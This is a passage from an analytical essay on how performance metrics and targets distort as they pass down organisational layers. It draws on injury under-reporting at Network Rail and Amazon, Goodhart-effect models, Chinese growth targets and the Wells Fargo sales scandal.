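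The GAO survey provides useful but indirect evidence on under-reporting by workers, because it relies on what practitioners saw and believed. It randomly sampled from about 4,000 practitioners, with a margin of error of up to seven percentage points. Half of them knew of worksites that rewarded workers for keeping recordable injuries low, and more than three-quarters thought workers sometimes avoided reporting an injury because of such schemes.

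In a hypothetical station where each of 150 workers gets a $50 group prize for a month without a recordable injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses her own $50 and costs her colleagues a total of $7,450. Her colleagues therefore have a reason to discourage her from reporting it, even if her manager says nothing. If the manager also has an injury target, both the manager and her colleagues gain from her silence, while she goes without treatment.

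The survey shows some sign of this. Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers to play down injuries, 61% knew of reward schemes where they treated people, compared with 41% of those who had felt no such pressure. This doesn't prove the rewards caused the pressure, since dangerous workplaces may be more likely to introduce rewards. And 72% of practitioners said the schemes also encouraged people to work safely. So if the recorded injury rate falls after a company introduces a bonus, the cause could be fewer injuries, less reporting or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the log.

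Under-recording is easier to prove in a particular case, because an inspector can compare a medical file with the log. But 44% of the practitioners thought pressure to play down injuries affected the accuracy of records, and 41% blamed officials who misread the rules. Because these shares are close, it would be a mistake to treat every missing entry as gaming.

### Little risk of a costly fine

OSHA's routine audits have posed little risk to managers who leave injuries unrecorded. At the time of GAO's study, the agency each year checked the records of about 250 of the roughly 130,000 worksites in the dangerous industries it surveyed. Inspectors usually arrived about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left, and they didn't always have to interview those who remained. GAO recommended making interviews compulsory and shortening the delay, and OSHA agreed.

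Since 2017, however, OSHA has been able to cite recordkeeping violations only from the previous six months, so an audit two years after an injury would come too late for a citation. Inspectors can still catch recent omissions after a complaint or referral, but in 2024 the maximum fine for a serious violation was just over $16,000. OSHA proposed less than $300,000 in fines for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years. The earlier condition for when gaming is worthwhile depends on the chance of detection and the penalty, and both are small for a company of that size. A site manager who could lose their job over a falsified log may consider the risk greater.

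OSHA also pursued Amazon over ergonomics, the physical strain caused by lifting, reaching and repeated movements. In December 2024, shortly before trials in ten cases were to begin, the two sides reached what the US Department of Labor called a corporate-wide settlement. Under the *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), OSHA withdrew the ergonomic citations at nine sites and raised the penalty at the tenth, in Waukegan, Illinois, from $15,625 to $145,000. Amazon said this concluded OSHA's investigation, according to Supply Chain Dive. The company agreed to keep encouraging prompt reports of muscle and joint injuries, but the dispute had been over hazards, not the accuracy of injury logs. The agreement runs until December 2026 unless the parties extend it.

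Federal prosecutors in New York have a separate civil inquiry into safety at Amazon's warehouses, and their referrals led to some of OSHA's inspections. Hindustan Times' *Amazon worker dies at Oregon warehouse, employees continue work around body* reported that the inquiry was still under way in April 2026. OSHA has fewer people to follow up such referrals because it lost an estimated 20% of its staff in 2025, according to Texas Public Radio.

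New York State has also begun investigating Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, mainly over productivity quotas and ergonomic training. Amazon says it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas. Irizarry Aponte's *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* quotes a worker's complaint that employees asked in June 2026 for a written evaluation of the on-site medical programme and a summary of its treatment protocols, and that Amazon had provided neither.

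## Injury targets and contractors at Network Rail

An outsider can sometimes tell from a company's injury totals alone that injuries are missing. In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation questioned the figures from Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, because they showed about one lost-time injury for every major injury. In this kind of work, the less serious injuries should be much more common. After the Unite union took up the matter, Network Rail's chairman asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the rail industry's safety body, to investigate.

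RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) traced one metric from the company's directors to the casual workers on its contractors' sites. Four reviewers held 81 interviews, with people ranging from the acting chief executive to track workers, and analysed the injury databases. Of the 36 people who gave evidence through the reviewers' confidential reporting line, 31 thought under-reporting was a problem, but the notice advertising the line had asked for examples of unreported injuries.

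RSSB acknowledges that the people it spoke to were not a statistically significant sample. It tested its findings on a panel from Network Rail, the contractors, the unions and the regulator, and every member recognised them. Some line managers deliberately kept the notice about the phone line from their staff, so it probably received fewer calls than it should have. Network Rail commissioned the review and could comment on a draft.

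### An accident rate for every layer

Under the British reporting rules of the time, known as RIDDOR, a lost-time injury was one that left somebody unable to do their full normal duties for more than three days in a row, not counting the day of the accident. Major injuries included amputations, most broken bones and some dislocations. Network Rail's accident frequency rate was the total number of lost-time injuries, major injuries and deaths per 100,000 hours worked over the previous 12 months, so one lost-time injury raised it as much as one death.

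Network Rail introduced targets for the injury rate in 2004, when it brought track maintenance in-house. It lowered them every year without a formula for the reductions and without assessing whether the new targets were achievable. Its main contractors, those working more than a million hours a year, had their own targets.

At that size, a single injury can decide whether a contractor meets its target. For example, a contractor that works one million hours with a target of 0.15 would meet it with one reportable accident, a rate of 0.10, but a second would raise the rate to 0.20. A third wouldn't change the result, and RSSB heard that companies could lose their focus on prevention once they had missed their target.

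Contractors cared about the rate because Network Rail dominated their market and considered it when choosing them for work. Network Rail had no fixed pass mark, but in 2006 it had suspended Carillion, a large contractor, from bidding for new work because of safety concerns that included its accident rate. Some in the industry believed that Carillion was being punished partly for reporting honestly. One contractor told RSSB that a route director at Network Rail would typically ring the contractor's managing director on a Monday morning and yell if there had been a reportable injury over the weekend.

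Four track-renewal companies also had a direct financial stake. In a good year they shared up to £1 million according to their scores, and the accident rate made up 6% of the score. RSSB calculated that dropping a place could cost a company perhaps £100,000. Losing future contracts would presumably have cost far more.

Some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting these injuries. Others paid injured workers to come back on light duties so that nobody would record a lost-time injury. Contractors could also lower the rate without hiding an injury, by crediting a project with hours worked elsewhere. If the contractor with two accidents in a million hours claimed another 400,000 hours, its rate would fall from 0.20 to 0.14, and it would meet its target.

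### Casual workers at the end of the chain

To cut costs, contractors had come to rely on workers with no guaranteed hours, who may have done as much as 80% of the contract work. These workers lost pay if they stayed at home injured, and they feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an accident. Contractors also said that Network Rail tested everyone near an accident for drugs and alcohol. Casual workers could then go up to ten days without pay while waiting for the results, so one worker's report could cost his colleagues a week's wages or more.

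Even a conscientious contractor could miss a lost-time injury among these workers. To classify an injury, the contractor had to know whether the worker could do his normal job on each of the following days, but he might be working for someone else by then or not answering his phone.

### League tables and accident-free days

Network Rail's own maintenance staff had additional incentives. From 2006 the company gave teams certificates for 100, 200 and 300 days without a reportable accident, and branded fleeces and mugs for 365. In October 2007 its maintenance director introduced a safety league table for the 40 delivery units, the local organisations that maintain the track. Units gained points for actions like removing hazards and inspecting sites, and lost points for accidents.

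A unit that reported a lost-time injury was penalised 50 points, but it could also lose a certificate worth far more. In 2009/10 a 365-day certificate was worth ten points for every member of staff, or 4,300 points for an average unit of 430 people. The 50-point penalty might be more than offset, because in the 2008/09 table a unit could earn up to 80 points for a good report on the accident.

The difference was even larger in the final score, because Network Rail converted most points to a figure per 100 staff but added the certificate points in full.

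| One reported lost-time injury in a unit of 430 staff, 2009/10 | Points | Effect on final score |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction for the injury | −50 | About −12 |
| Good accident report | Up to +60 | Up to about +14 |
| Loss of a 365-day certificate | −4,300 | −4,300 |

A unit lost roughly another 5,100 points if it would otherwise have gone on to 500 days. In September 2009 Network Rail made the large awards much harder to win by requiring teams to avoid all lost-time accidents, including those with absences too short to be reportable, so one worker missing a single day after an accident could end the team's run.

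These points affected the rankings less than their size suggests, because even the lowest-placed unit finished 2009/10 with 28,400 points. When Network Rail recalculated that year's table without the injury deductions and certificates, the top and bottom units kept their places. The largest change was one unit's fall from 29th to 38th, which would have put it in the bottom ten, whose managers had to explain themselves to the maintenance director every four weeks.

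Local managers passed the pressure on. Delivery units posted the number of accident-free days under each section manager's name, and some section managers responded by denying overtime to workers who reported accidents or giving them bad shifts. Staff noticed that some senior managers who used to ask "How's the guy?" after an accident now asked how long he would be off. Managers also suspected one another of gaming other parts of the table, citing a unit that found several hypodermic needles in one place and claimed points for each as a separate hazard.

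By RSSB's estimate, however, about 80% of the missing injuries were in Infrastructure Projects, the part of Network Rail that relied on contractors. The league tables did not cover it, and its reports of lost-time injuries were already low in 2005/06, before the certificates existed. The contractors' fear of losing work is therefore a better explanation for most of the gap. In Maintenance, the timing does fit the league tables, but Network Rail was also reorganising its workforce, and workers feared that reporting an accident would get them selected for redundancy.

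### One lost-time injury for every major injury

The regulator's test relied on the old observation that less serious accidents usually outnumber serious ones. A broken leg is harder for a manager to hide than a strained back. If lost-time injuries fall much faster than major injuries, either the work has changed or some lost-time injuries are missing from the records.

| Lost-time injuries per major injury | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects |
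|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Roughly July to December 2010 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Much of the fall may have come from managers misclassifying injuries that workers had reported. In the summer of 2010, Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors again on the reporting rules. Over the next six four-week periods they recorded 801 minor injuries, close to the 835 in the same months of 2009, but classed 82 of them as reportable, compared with 32 the year before. Network Rail's directors attributed the fall to better gloves and a ban on Stanley knives for jobs such as stripping cables, which would prevent cuts but few broken legs. The rebound in reportable injuries makes this hard to accept as the main cause.

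### The estimate of 500 to 600 missing injuries

Network Rail rechecked five years of its own records and added a net total of only 76 lost-time injuries. Many of the records lacked detail, and it was too late to ask the people involved. RSSB therefore estimated the number from the ratio:

missing injuries = (expected ratio × major injuries) − recorded lost-time injuries.

If a group of contractors had 50 major injuries, and three lost-time injuries were expected for each major one, the group would be expected to have 150 lost-time injuries. If it had recorded only 35, then 115 would be missing from the records.

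RSSB considered 3 a reasonable ratio for this work, based on Network Rail's earlier figures, its figures since the briefing, and similar industries. At that ratio, about 480 injuries went unreported in Infrastructure Projects over the five years to March 2010, and 112 in Maintenance over the last two of those years. At a ratio of 2.7, the average since the briefing, the total falls from nearly 600 to about 500. The published range is therefore 500 to 600, or 37% to 42% of the lost-time injuries that the two functions should have reported. For Network Rail as a whole, the range is 27% to 34%.

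A lower ratio would change the result much more. British construction firms reported about two lost-time injuries for each major injury. Infrastructure Projects typically had 40 to 60 major injuries a year, so using the construction ratio would cut its estimated 480 by 200 to 300. Construction firms probably under-report too, which would make their true ratio higher than 2. The evidence for substantial under-reporting is strong, but the figure of 500 to 600 is much less certain.

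### A target based on false figures

The missing injuries also made the next year's target harder to meet. At the end of 2009/10 Network Rail recorded a rate of 0.159 accidents per 100,000 hours, well below its target of 0.196. It set the 2010/11 target at 0.150, which looked like a cut of 6%. After it added the under-reported injuries it knew about, the 2009/10 rate rose to 0.18, so meeting the new target required a cut of 17%.

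Even 0.18 was probably too low, because it left out the injuries that Network Rail could not identify. An honest manager had to match an improvement that came partly from leaving injuries out of the count. The company lowered the target every year, which would have made the problem worse if other managers met it by leaving out more injuries.

### Directors, bonuses and misunderstandings

RSSB found no evidence that directors or senior managers had told anyone to hide injuries or misinterpret the rules. The directors seem to have believed the falling rate, and nobody formally audited the data behind it. The directors' safety training did not cover injury ratios. The regulator mentioned the falling ratio in its papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09 but did not highlight the concern or ask for action. Members of the review's panel said that directors tended to welcome good news and become defensive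 about bad news. This attitude would have made the error easier to miss, though it does not amount to deliberate ignorance.

RSSB judged that the bonus schemes do not explain much either. None of Network Rail's schemes tied pay directly to the accident rate. The committee that set directors' bonuses could take safety into account, and in 2009/10 it cut them by a fifth, mainly because of safety, after a year in which an employee and two contractors died. RSSB concluded that correcting the lost-time figures would have made little or no difference to the committee's decisions, because it would have raised the company's severity-weighted measure of harm by only about 5.5%.

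This reasoning is more convincing for directors than for the people below them. A delivery unit's league-table score counted towards its manager's annual rating, which affected the manager's bonus. RSSB could not examine the full range of contractors' bonus schemes, but one contractor said a single reportable accident reduced its company bonus by 10% to 15%. The finding on bonuses is therefore weakest for the contractors, where most of the injuries were missing.

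Network Rail (2011) welcomed the review and told the press that the review had found no link between under-reporting and executive bonuses. The review had described an indirect link, though not a significant one. The company also put under-reporting at around 34%, which is the top of the range for all its functions but below the range for the two most affected.

Some of the pressure came from misunderstandings. Frontline staff thought that reportable accidents had the largest influence on the league table, but managers' safety tours supplied about 40% of the average unit's points. Staff told RSSB, however, that the table would not stop them reporting an injury. Their worries about absence may have mattered more. Three absences in six months could start a formal process that might end in dismissal, and workers generally believed that time off after an accident counted like illness, although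 managers could choose to leave it out. Section managers dreaded having to go to London to see the maintenance director after each reportable accident. They expected a reprimand, but the meetings seem to have been group discussions of safety.

The accident forms caused honest errors as well. Until December 2010 they recorded whether a worker had lost time and for how many days, and the database used this to classify the injury as reportable or not. If a track worker with a bad knee came back after two days to answer telephones, the database would not classify the injury as reportable, even though he still couldn't do his normal job. RSSB still judged that deliberate rule-breaking was by far the largest part of the problem. That judgement depends heavily on the interviews, because the rebound after the 2010 briefing could have happened either because managers had learned the rules or because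 they knew somebody was checking.

### The redesign and the later audits

Network Rail cut the league table from 33 scored items to ten, all for positive safety actions. Units no longer lost points for reportable injuries or gained them for certificates. RSSB recommended going further by dropping the accident rate as a target, removing it from bonuses and contractors' scorecards, and no longer publishing accident-free days by section manager. It also suggested monitoring the ratio of lost-time to major injuries, but warned against treating a ratio of 3 as a rigid standard. A manager could meet a fixed ratio by hiding major injuries.

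The engineering consultancy Arup audited Network Rail's safety data for the company and its regulator. Arup's *AO/022 Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk Report* (2012) found that Network Rail had ended the links to bonuses and removed accident-rate targets at all but the highest level, where the government required one. Arup raised its confidence rating for the accident-rate data by one step, to the level the regulator wanted.

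In roughly the first half of 2011/12, Maintenance recorded 4.5 lost-time injuries per major injury, up from 0.95 in 2009/10 by Arup's figures. The ratio in Infrastructure Projects rose from 0.45 to only 1.6, below the norm of 2 that the auditors took from construction. Reporting had recovered less in Infrastructure Projects, where contractors did most of the work. Arup's ratios for 2009/10 are lower than those in RSSB's revised data, but both sources show a rise.

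Arup's *AO/038* (2013), which mentions the "demise" of the league tables, compared six large contractors' records with the regulator's list of reported accidents. Four contractors' records matched the list. Carillion had recorded 13 accidents and Babcock nine, but the regulator listed only three for each. Both companies' records showed that they had reported the extra accidents. Some of those reports had gone to a different authority, and the regulator's website issued no receipts, so a gap between the two lists does not by itself show that a company hid accidents. Network Rail and its contractors still did not routinely compare their records.

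For its 2012 audit, Arup visited two small companies that supplied self-employed workers to larger contractors. Neither had heard of Network Rail's campaign to encourage reports of near misses, and one poorly understood the rules on reporting accidents. The auditors thought that most of these self-employed workers would ignore a minor injury to protect their next job. They saw no direct evidence of under-reporting at either company, but neither company had recorded a recent accident for them to check.

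## How distortion grows, or shrinks, from one layer to the next

An instruction from Network Rail could pass through a main contractor and a labour supplier before it reached a self-employed track worker. Whether each of these three handovers adds to the distortion depends partly on whether the layers pass down an intention, a score or a target.

### Intentions that weaken at each handover

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that orders change as they pass down through a large organisation, so the people at the top control less than they appear to. Oliver Williamson turned this idea into a formula in "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" (1967). He assumed that each level carries out only a fixed fraction of what the level above intended, and used the accumulated loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit.

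If each handover loses a share *e* of the intent that reaches it, the share lost after *k* handovers is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*.

If each handover loses 3% of the intent that reaches it (*e* = 3%), 97% of the original intent remains after the first handover and 94.1% after the second. Five handovers lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give the figures for five and ten handovers as an illustration in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They chose the 3% rather than measuring it.

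The loss grows with every layer, but more slowly than simple addition would suggest. If each handover loses 3% of the remaining intent, ten handovers would lose about 26% rather than 30%. At this rate, it would take 23 handovers to lose half the intent, and Amazon's delivery chain, with three handovers between the company and the driver, would lose 8.7%. A single bad handover can matter more than the length of the chain, since one manager who loses 30% of the intent does more damage than ten who lose 3% each.

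This model assumes that intent is a single quantity, that every handover loses the same share of it, and that nobody restores what an earlier layer lost. The first assumption is probably the least realistic. If a lead firm asks for fast and careful deliveries, the demand for speed may reach the driver intact while the demand for care disappears.

### Scores that drift away from the goal

Each layer may also judge the layer below by a different proxy. Suppose a lead firm wants good service and measures it by the completion rate. The contractor finds that drivers who finish on time tend to have high completion rates, so it rewards finishing on time. The dispatcher watches how many stops each driver has made by 11 a.m., because that predicts who will finish on time.

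Suppose each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the one above it, where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose also that service and the three measures are jointly normal, meaning that they follow bell curves and have straight-line relationships, and that each measure depends only on the one above it. The correlations then multiply, so the correlation with good service is 0.8 for the completion rate, 0.64 for finishing on time, and 0.51 for the 11 a.m. count.

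Suppose the true quality of drivers' service averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and the company promotes the top 5% of drivers on one of these measures. The top 5% of a normal distribution average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the average true quality of the promoted drivers is 100 + 15 × 2.06 × the measure's correlation with true quality.

| Measure used to choose the top 5% | Correlation with true quality | Average true quality of those chosen | Chosen drivers who are worse than average |
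|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 131 | None |
| Completion rate | 0.80 | 125 | About 1 in 200 |
| Finishing on time | 0.64 | 120 | About 1 in 20 |
| Stops by 11 a.m. | 0.51 | 116 | About 1 in 9 |

Promoting drivers on the 11 a.m. count still works better than choosing them at random, but the company gets only about half the benefit of promoting on true quality. The figures in the table also depend on the correlations staying at 0.8 once the company starts to reward the measures, but a Goodhart effect would lower them. If each correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the correlation at the end of the chain would fall from 0.51 to 0.34. Yohan John and colleagues examined Goodhart effects in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), including in nested systems, where one level's goal is a proxy for the goal of the level above.

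Stricter selection still helps when the errors are normal. Promoting the top 1% on the 11 a.m. count instead of the top 5% would raise the group's average true quality from 116 to about 120. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case. As the threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group falls towards zero, but the group's average on the goal keeps improving. The paper proves this for normal distributions in which the goal varies more than the error.

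The outcome can be much worse if errors are occasionally enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang examined errors that follow a power law, which produces extreme values far more often than a bell curve does. Their results suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A contractor that can enter any figure it likes could produce such errors, so a lead firm that rewards only the highest scores may mostly be rewarding contractors that falsify their figures.

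Who makes the largest errors also matters. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors tend to occur where the true goal is low, and pushing the proxy ever higher drives the goal towards its minimum. This could happen among contractors if those who provide the worst service have the most to gain from falsifying their scores.

If managers badly game even one metric, that may be enough to keep their superiors from promoting the most capable. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2019) studied the promotion of Chinese mayors who had to enforce the One Child Policy. Mayors' self-reported results predicted who was promoted, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. The government seems to have wanted to promote capable mayors but underestimated how much they could misreport.

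None of this formal work on Goodhart effects models a chain of managers, so the multiplication rests on assuming that each layer sees only the measure above it. A dispatcher who also reads customers' complaints learns something about service that the 11 a.m. count doesn't measure. If she uses what she learns to decide whom to reward, the correlation at the end of the chain will be higher than 0.51.

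### Targets that rise on the way down

Suppose a lead firm needs 150 stops from each route. Its regional manager adds 10% as a safety margin and asks the contractor for 165. The contractor adds another 10% and asks the dispatcher for 182, and the dispatcher does the same and asks the driver for 200. The driver's target is 33% higher than the lead firm needs because the three margins compound (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33).

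If a driver who follows every rule can complete at most 180 stops, the regional manager's target is hard but possible. The contractor's target of 182, after the second increase, can't be met honestly. If each layer had added only 5%, the driver could have honestly met the final target of 174.

Each addition may look prudent to the person who makes it, but the regional manager, the contractor and the dispatcher are all protecting themselves against the same bad day, and they may not know about one another's additions. The lead firm may not notice either. If the driver completes 180 stops, the firm gets 30 more than it needed, while the dispatcher records her as 20 short of her target.

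The model assumes every layer adds the same percentage and enforces its own target. If the dispatcher asks for 200 and accepts 180 without complaint, nobody has to cheat. But if a driver would lose a shift for missing the target, she has a reason to game it.

### Which errors cancel out

Averaging reports from many units can remove some of the error. Suppose 25 depots report their completion rates with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Some depots report rates that are too high and others report rates that are too low, so the standard deviation of the error in their average is only 5/√25, or 1 point.

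Now suppose each depot inflates its figure by 5 points to avoid a bad ranking. The average is then 5 points too high, and would be even with 2,500 depots. Averaging reduces error when overstatements offset understatements, but here every depot overstates. Gaming tends to cause shared bias because the same target gives everyone a reason to err in the same direction. The schedulers in Phoenix had a reason to shorten the recorded waits and none to lengthen them.

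Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies for the same goal might make the result more robust. This would help less if one manager could inflate all of them. Averaging also doesn't help a contractor whose bonus depends on its own score, because nothing offsets the random error in that score.

Two layers can also have opposite biases. Suppose a depot can handle 200 stops, but its manager reports 180 to get an easier target. Head office suspects this and adds 10%, so the target becomes 198 and the two distortions almost cancel out. But an honest manager who reports 200 gets a target of 220, and will probably report less next year. Once head office expects managers to understate, it can mistake an honest warning for bargaining.

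A manager who corrects a bad target can remove distortion that several layers have added. A dispatcher who knows that drivers can manage 180 stops might ignore the contractor's 182 and ask for 160. In the chain of scores, a contractor who rides in the vans sees the service directly and no longer has to rely on the completion rate. But unless the people above accept the correction, the manager may have to answer for the shortfall.

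### Growth targets in China

Chinese local government is a good place to look for rising targets because officials at each level announce their own. The central government sets a target for economic growth, then provinces, cities and counties set theirs. Growth in an official's territory affects their chance of promotion. In *Target Setting in Tournaments*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested an explanation for why the targets rise at lower levels. Their earlier draft (2017) gives the average targets.

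| Annual growth target | 2006 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Provinces (average) | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Cities (average) | 13.0% | 8.7% |

In 2006 the average province set a target 28% above the central one, and the average city then added another 27%. Every province aimed higher than the centre and at least 83% of cities aimed higher than their province, so a few ambitious places do not account for the increases. The draft also reports higher targets in counties than in cities, but only from Shanxi, Fujian and Gansu provinces.

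By 2015 provinces were adding 18% and cities only 6%. The year before, President Xi Jinping had announced that growth would count for less in judging local leaders. About four of the 31 provinces set targets below the central one in 2015, which no province had done in the annual plans since at least 1997. The hierarchy had as many layers as before, so the amount each layer added was not fixed. It probably depended on what central leaders rewarded and how fast officials thought the economy could grow.

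Li and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of rivals an official has. China has 31 provincial-level units, while an average province has 10 or 11 cities and an average city has eight or nine counties. An official with little chance of promotion may stop trying if the target is too demanding. City leaders have fewer direct rivals than provincial leaders, so they have a better chance of promotion, and a province can set them a more demanding target before they give up. Data from the five-year plans partly support this account. Provincial targets were about 0.13 percentage points lower for each additional economically important city in the province.

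In this account, superiors choose rising targets as an incentive, whereas in the example of the 150 stops, managers raise targets to protect themselves. Rising targets need not involve gaming. Provinces and cities with higher targets tended to report higher growth, and in provinces the same was true of electricity consumption, which Li and colleagues checked because of doubts about China's GDP figures.

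Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, found signs of gaming when they compared reported growth with the targets. Cities narrowly met or beat their target about five times as often as they narrowly missed it, and provinces about four times as often. Honest reporting would be unlikely to produce such a sharp break at the target. The larger imbalance among cities is consistent with distortion growing at lower levels, but a comparison of only two levels is weak evidence.

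Officials can also reach a target by spending more. *Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports that when a region falls short, it increases infrastructure investment, land sales and local government debt. A new road adds to GDP without any false figures, even if few people use it. In a job-market paper, Chen estimates that more than 80% of the observed effect reflects real economic activity, but cannot fully rule out manipulated data. Chen also disputes Li and colleagues' view that the targets are only guidelines.

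A target can be impossible even if the layers in between don't raise it. In 1958 China's central government began to assign grain targets to most counties, and all of these targets seem to have been unrealistically high. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, found that they led the state to take too much grain. An increase of one standard deviation in a county's target raised its 1960 death rate by 18 per 1,000 people.

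### Wells Fargo, from head office to the branch

The American bank Wells Fargo scored its branch staff on how many accounts, cards and other products they sold. Some of them opened accounts without the customer's permission, and about 1.5 million deposit accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 may have been unauthorised. The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation, in which lawyers carried out 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) traces the sales goals from the head of the retail division down to branch staff.

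The division's leaders set goals they often knew were unattainable. Staff called these "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Many regions therefore could not meet the goals honestly, even before any manager below had added anything. The division then passed the goals down to regions and branches and ranked people against one another at each level. Sales generally made up 20% to 25% of the incentive-pay requirements for senior regional managers and a third for district managers, so sales counted for more at the lower level.

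Some regional managers increased the pressure to sell. Shelley Freeman, who ran the Los Angeles region, told her staff in August 2007 that they had reached 99% of their product goal. "I hate numbers that start with 9!" she wrote, adding that she preferred 105 or 110. In Arizona, Pam Conboy took her region from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, through several calls a day about sales and what witnesses considered good management. The bank also required that 87.5% of new accounts receive more than a token deposit from the customer. Conboy advised a district manager to stay above that minimum but not to aim for 100%, because the team would miss sales.

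Other managers tried to reduce the pressure. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast from 2010, argued for changes to the goals, and leaders in several regions wanted to stop rewarding second checking accounts for customers who already had one. The division's leaders saw this as negotiation or an excuse for poor management. Carrie Tolstedt, who headed the division, told Stevens to stop discussing the matter with the bank's chief risk officer. The division lowered its goals modestly for 2013 and again for 2014, but they remained unachievable. In those later years it also began setting goals for individual branches to prevent unreasonable allocations, which suggests that managers in between had been dividing the regional goals badly.

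The lawyers reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had left after investigations into their sales. Branch staff often said that their branch manager had directed the misconduct or given them improper guidance. Branch managers often complained of pressure from above but rarely said that anyone had explicitly told them to break the rules, and employees accused district managers of doing so in only nine records. In some branches, a demand that began as a number from the division became repeated emails or calls to the branch manager, and then an instruction to the banker to open an account. However, these records were not a random sample, and a hint from a district manager would leave less trace than an order from a branch manager.

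Bad practices also spread between units at the same level, which none of the three models covers. Bankers who changed branches took their methods with them, and the division sent regional leaders to learn from Conboy in Arizona.

### Junk accounts in next year's goal

The distortion at Wells Fargo also built up from one year to the next. The bank based new goals on the previous year's sales, and regional leaders complained that those sales included many "junk" accounts that customers didn't need. If a branch sold 100 accounts, of which customers wanted only 80, and the bank asked for 10% more each year, the next year's goal would be 110 accounts, 30 more than customers had wanted.

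| Invented example | Sales goal | Accounts customers want | Junk accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 80 | 30 |
| Year 3 | 121 | 80 | 41 |

The goal rises by 21% in two years, but the number of junk accounts needed to meet it roughly doubles. Distortion can grow this way without additional layers if head office treats last year's figures as genuine, as Network Rail did when it set its 2010/11 accident target.

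The bank's figures fit this explanation. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to reach. It began to recover in 2013, when the division first lowered its goals, and exceeded 95% by 2016. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell to 958 in early 2016. The improvement could also have come from the *Los Angeles Times* exposing the practices in late 2013 and the bank starting to check sales more closely.

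Some bankers gamed the funding rate too, by moving a customer's money from one account into another so that the new account would count as funded. But the trends in Los Angeles stayed the same when the investigators removed the suspected cases from the figures.

The directors commissioned the investigation into their own bank, so they had an interest in where the blame fell. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017), the corporate-governance commentator Eleanor Bloxham argued that they had largely ignored the board's role. The investigators did criticise the board for accepting vague plans and for not pressing harder to replace Tolstedt. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017).

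### Is compounding a fact or an inference?

To show that distortion compounds, a researcher would have to measure the gap between the score and the real goal at every layer. Neither the Chinese research nor the Wells Fargo investigation did this. Li and colleagues show that targets rose over two steps across most of China, but a higher target does not by itself show that the reported results were less truthful. The Wells Fargo investigators traced the pressure through the whole chain but did not publish the goals that each manager set for the people below, so it is impossible to say whether a branch in Los Angeles faced 100% of its share of the regional goal or 133%.

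Misconduct at Wells Fargo clustered where regional managers pushed hardest, which is good evidence that one layer can make a bad target worse. But the West Coast still had a disproportionate share of violations after Stevens took over and argued for lower goals. Several regional leaders blamed the division for insisting that the region's high sales growth continue. In that case, most of the distortion may have come from the top, and the managers below passed it on.

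The evidence that distortion builds up over time is stronger than the evidence that it grows with each layer. Network Rail and Wells Fargo both based new targets on figures that gaming had already improved, and there are records of how this made the next target harder to meet.

A fair test of the effect of layers would send the same target through chains of different lengths. The Network Rail case comes close, because most of the unreported injuries were among contractors, but the cause could be the contractors' fear of losing work or their use of casual labour rather than the extra layer. The steady rates in the models, such as a 3% loss or a 10% addition at each step, are assumptions that nobody has measured in a workplace. Experiments are easier to run with AI agents, where researchers can vary the number of handovers and measure the resulting errors.

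## Managers and contractors who shield workers from metrics

Lisa Stevens argued for lower sales goals at Wells Fargo, but the goals stayed too high to meet. A manager who can't change a target may still be able to shield workers from it by absorbing the pressure, restating the demand in other terms, or keeping the metric in name only while running daily work by different rules.

### Buffering, translation and decoupling

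In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson argued that organisations protect their core work from outside disturbance, which he called buffering. A factory might, for example, keep a stock of parts so that a late delivery doesn't stop production. A dispatcher who asks drivers for 160 stops instead of the contractor's target of 182 does something similar if he takes the complaints about the shortfall himself.

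Managers can partly shield workers from a metric by translating it into specific tasks. A driver who hears only that her completion rate is too low learns little about what to do differently. Her dispatcher could instead ask her to collect the gate codes for two apartment blocks before she leaves, which still puts pressure on her but gives her a task she can finish.

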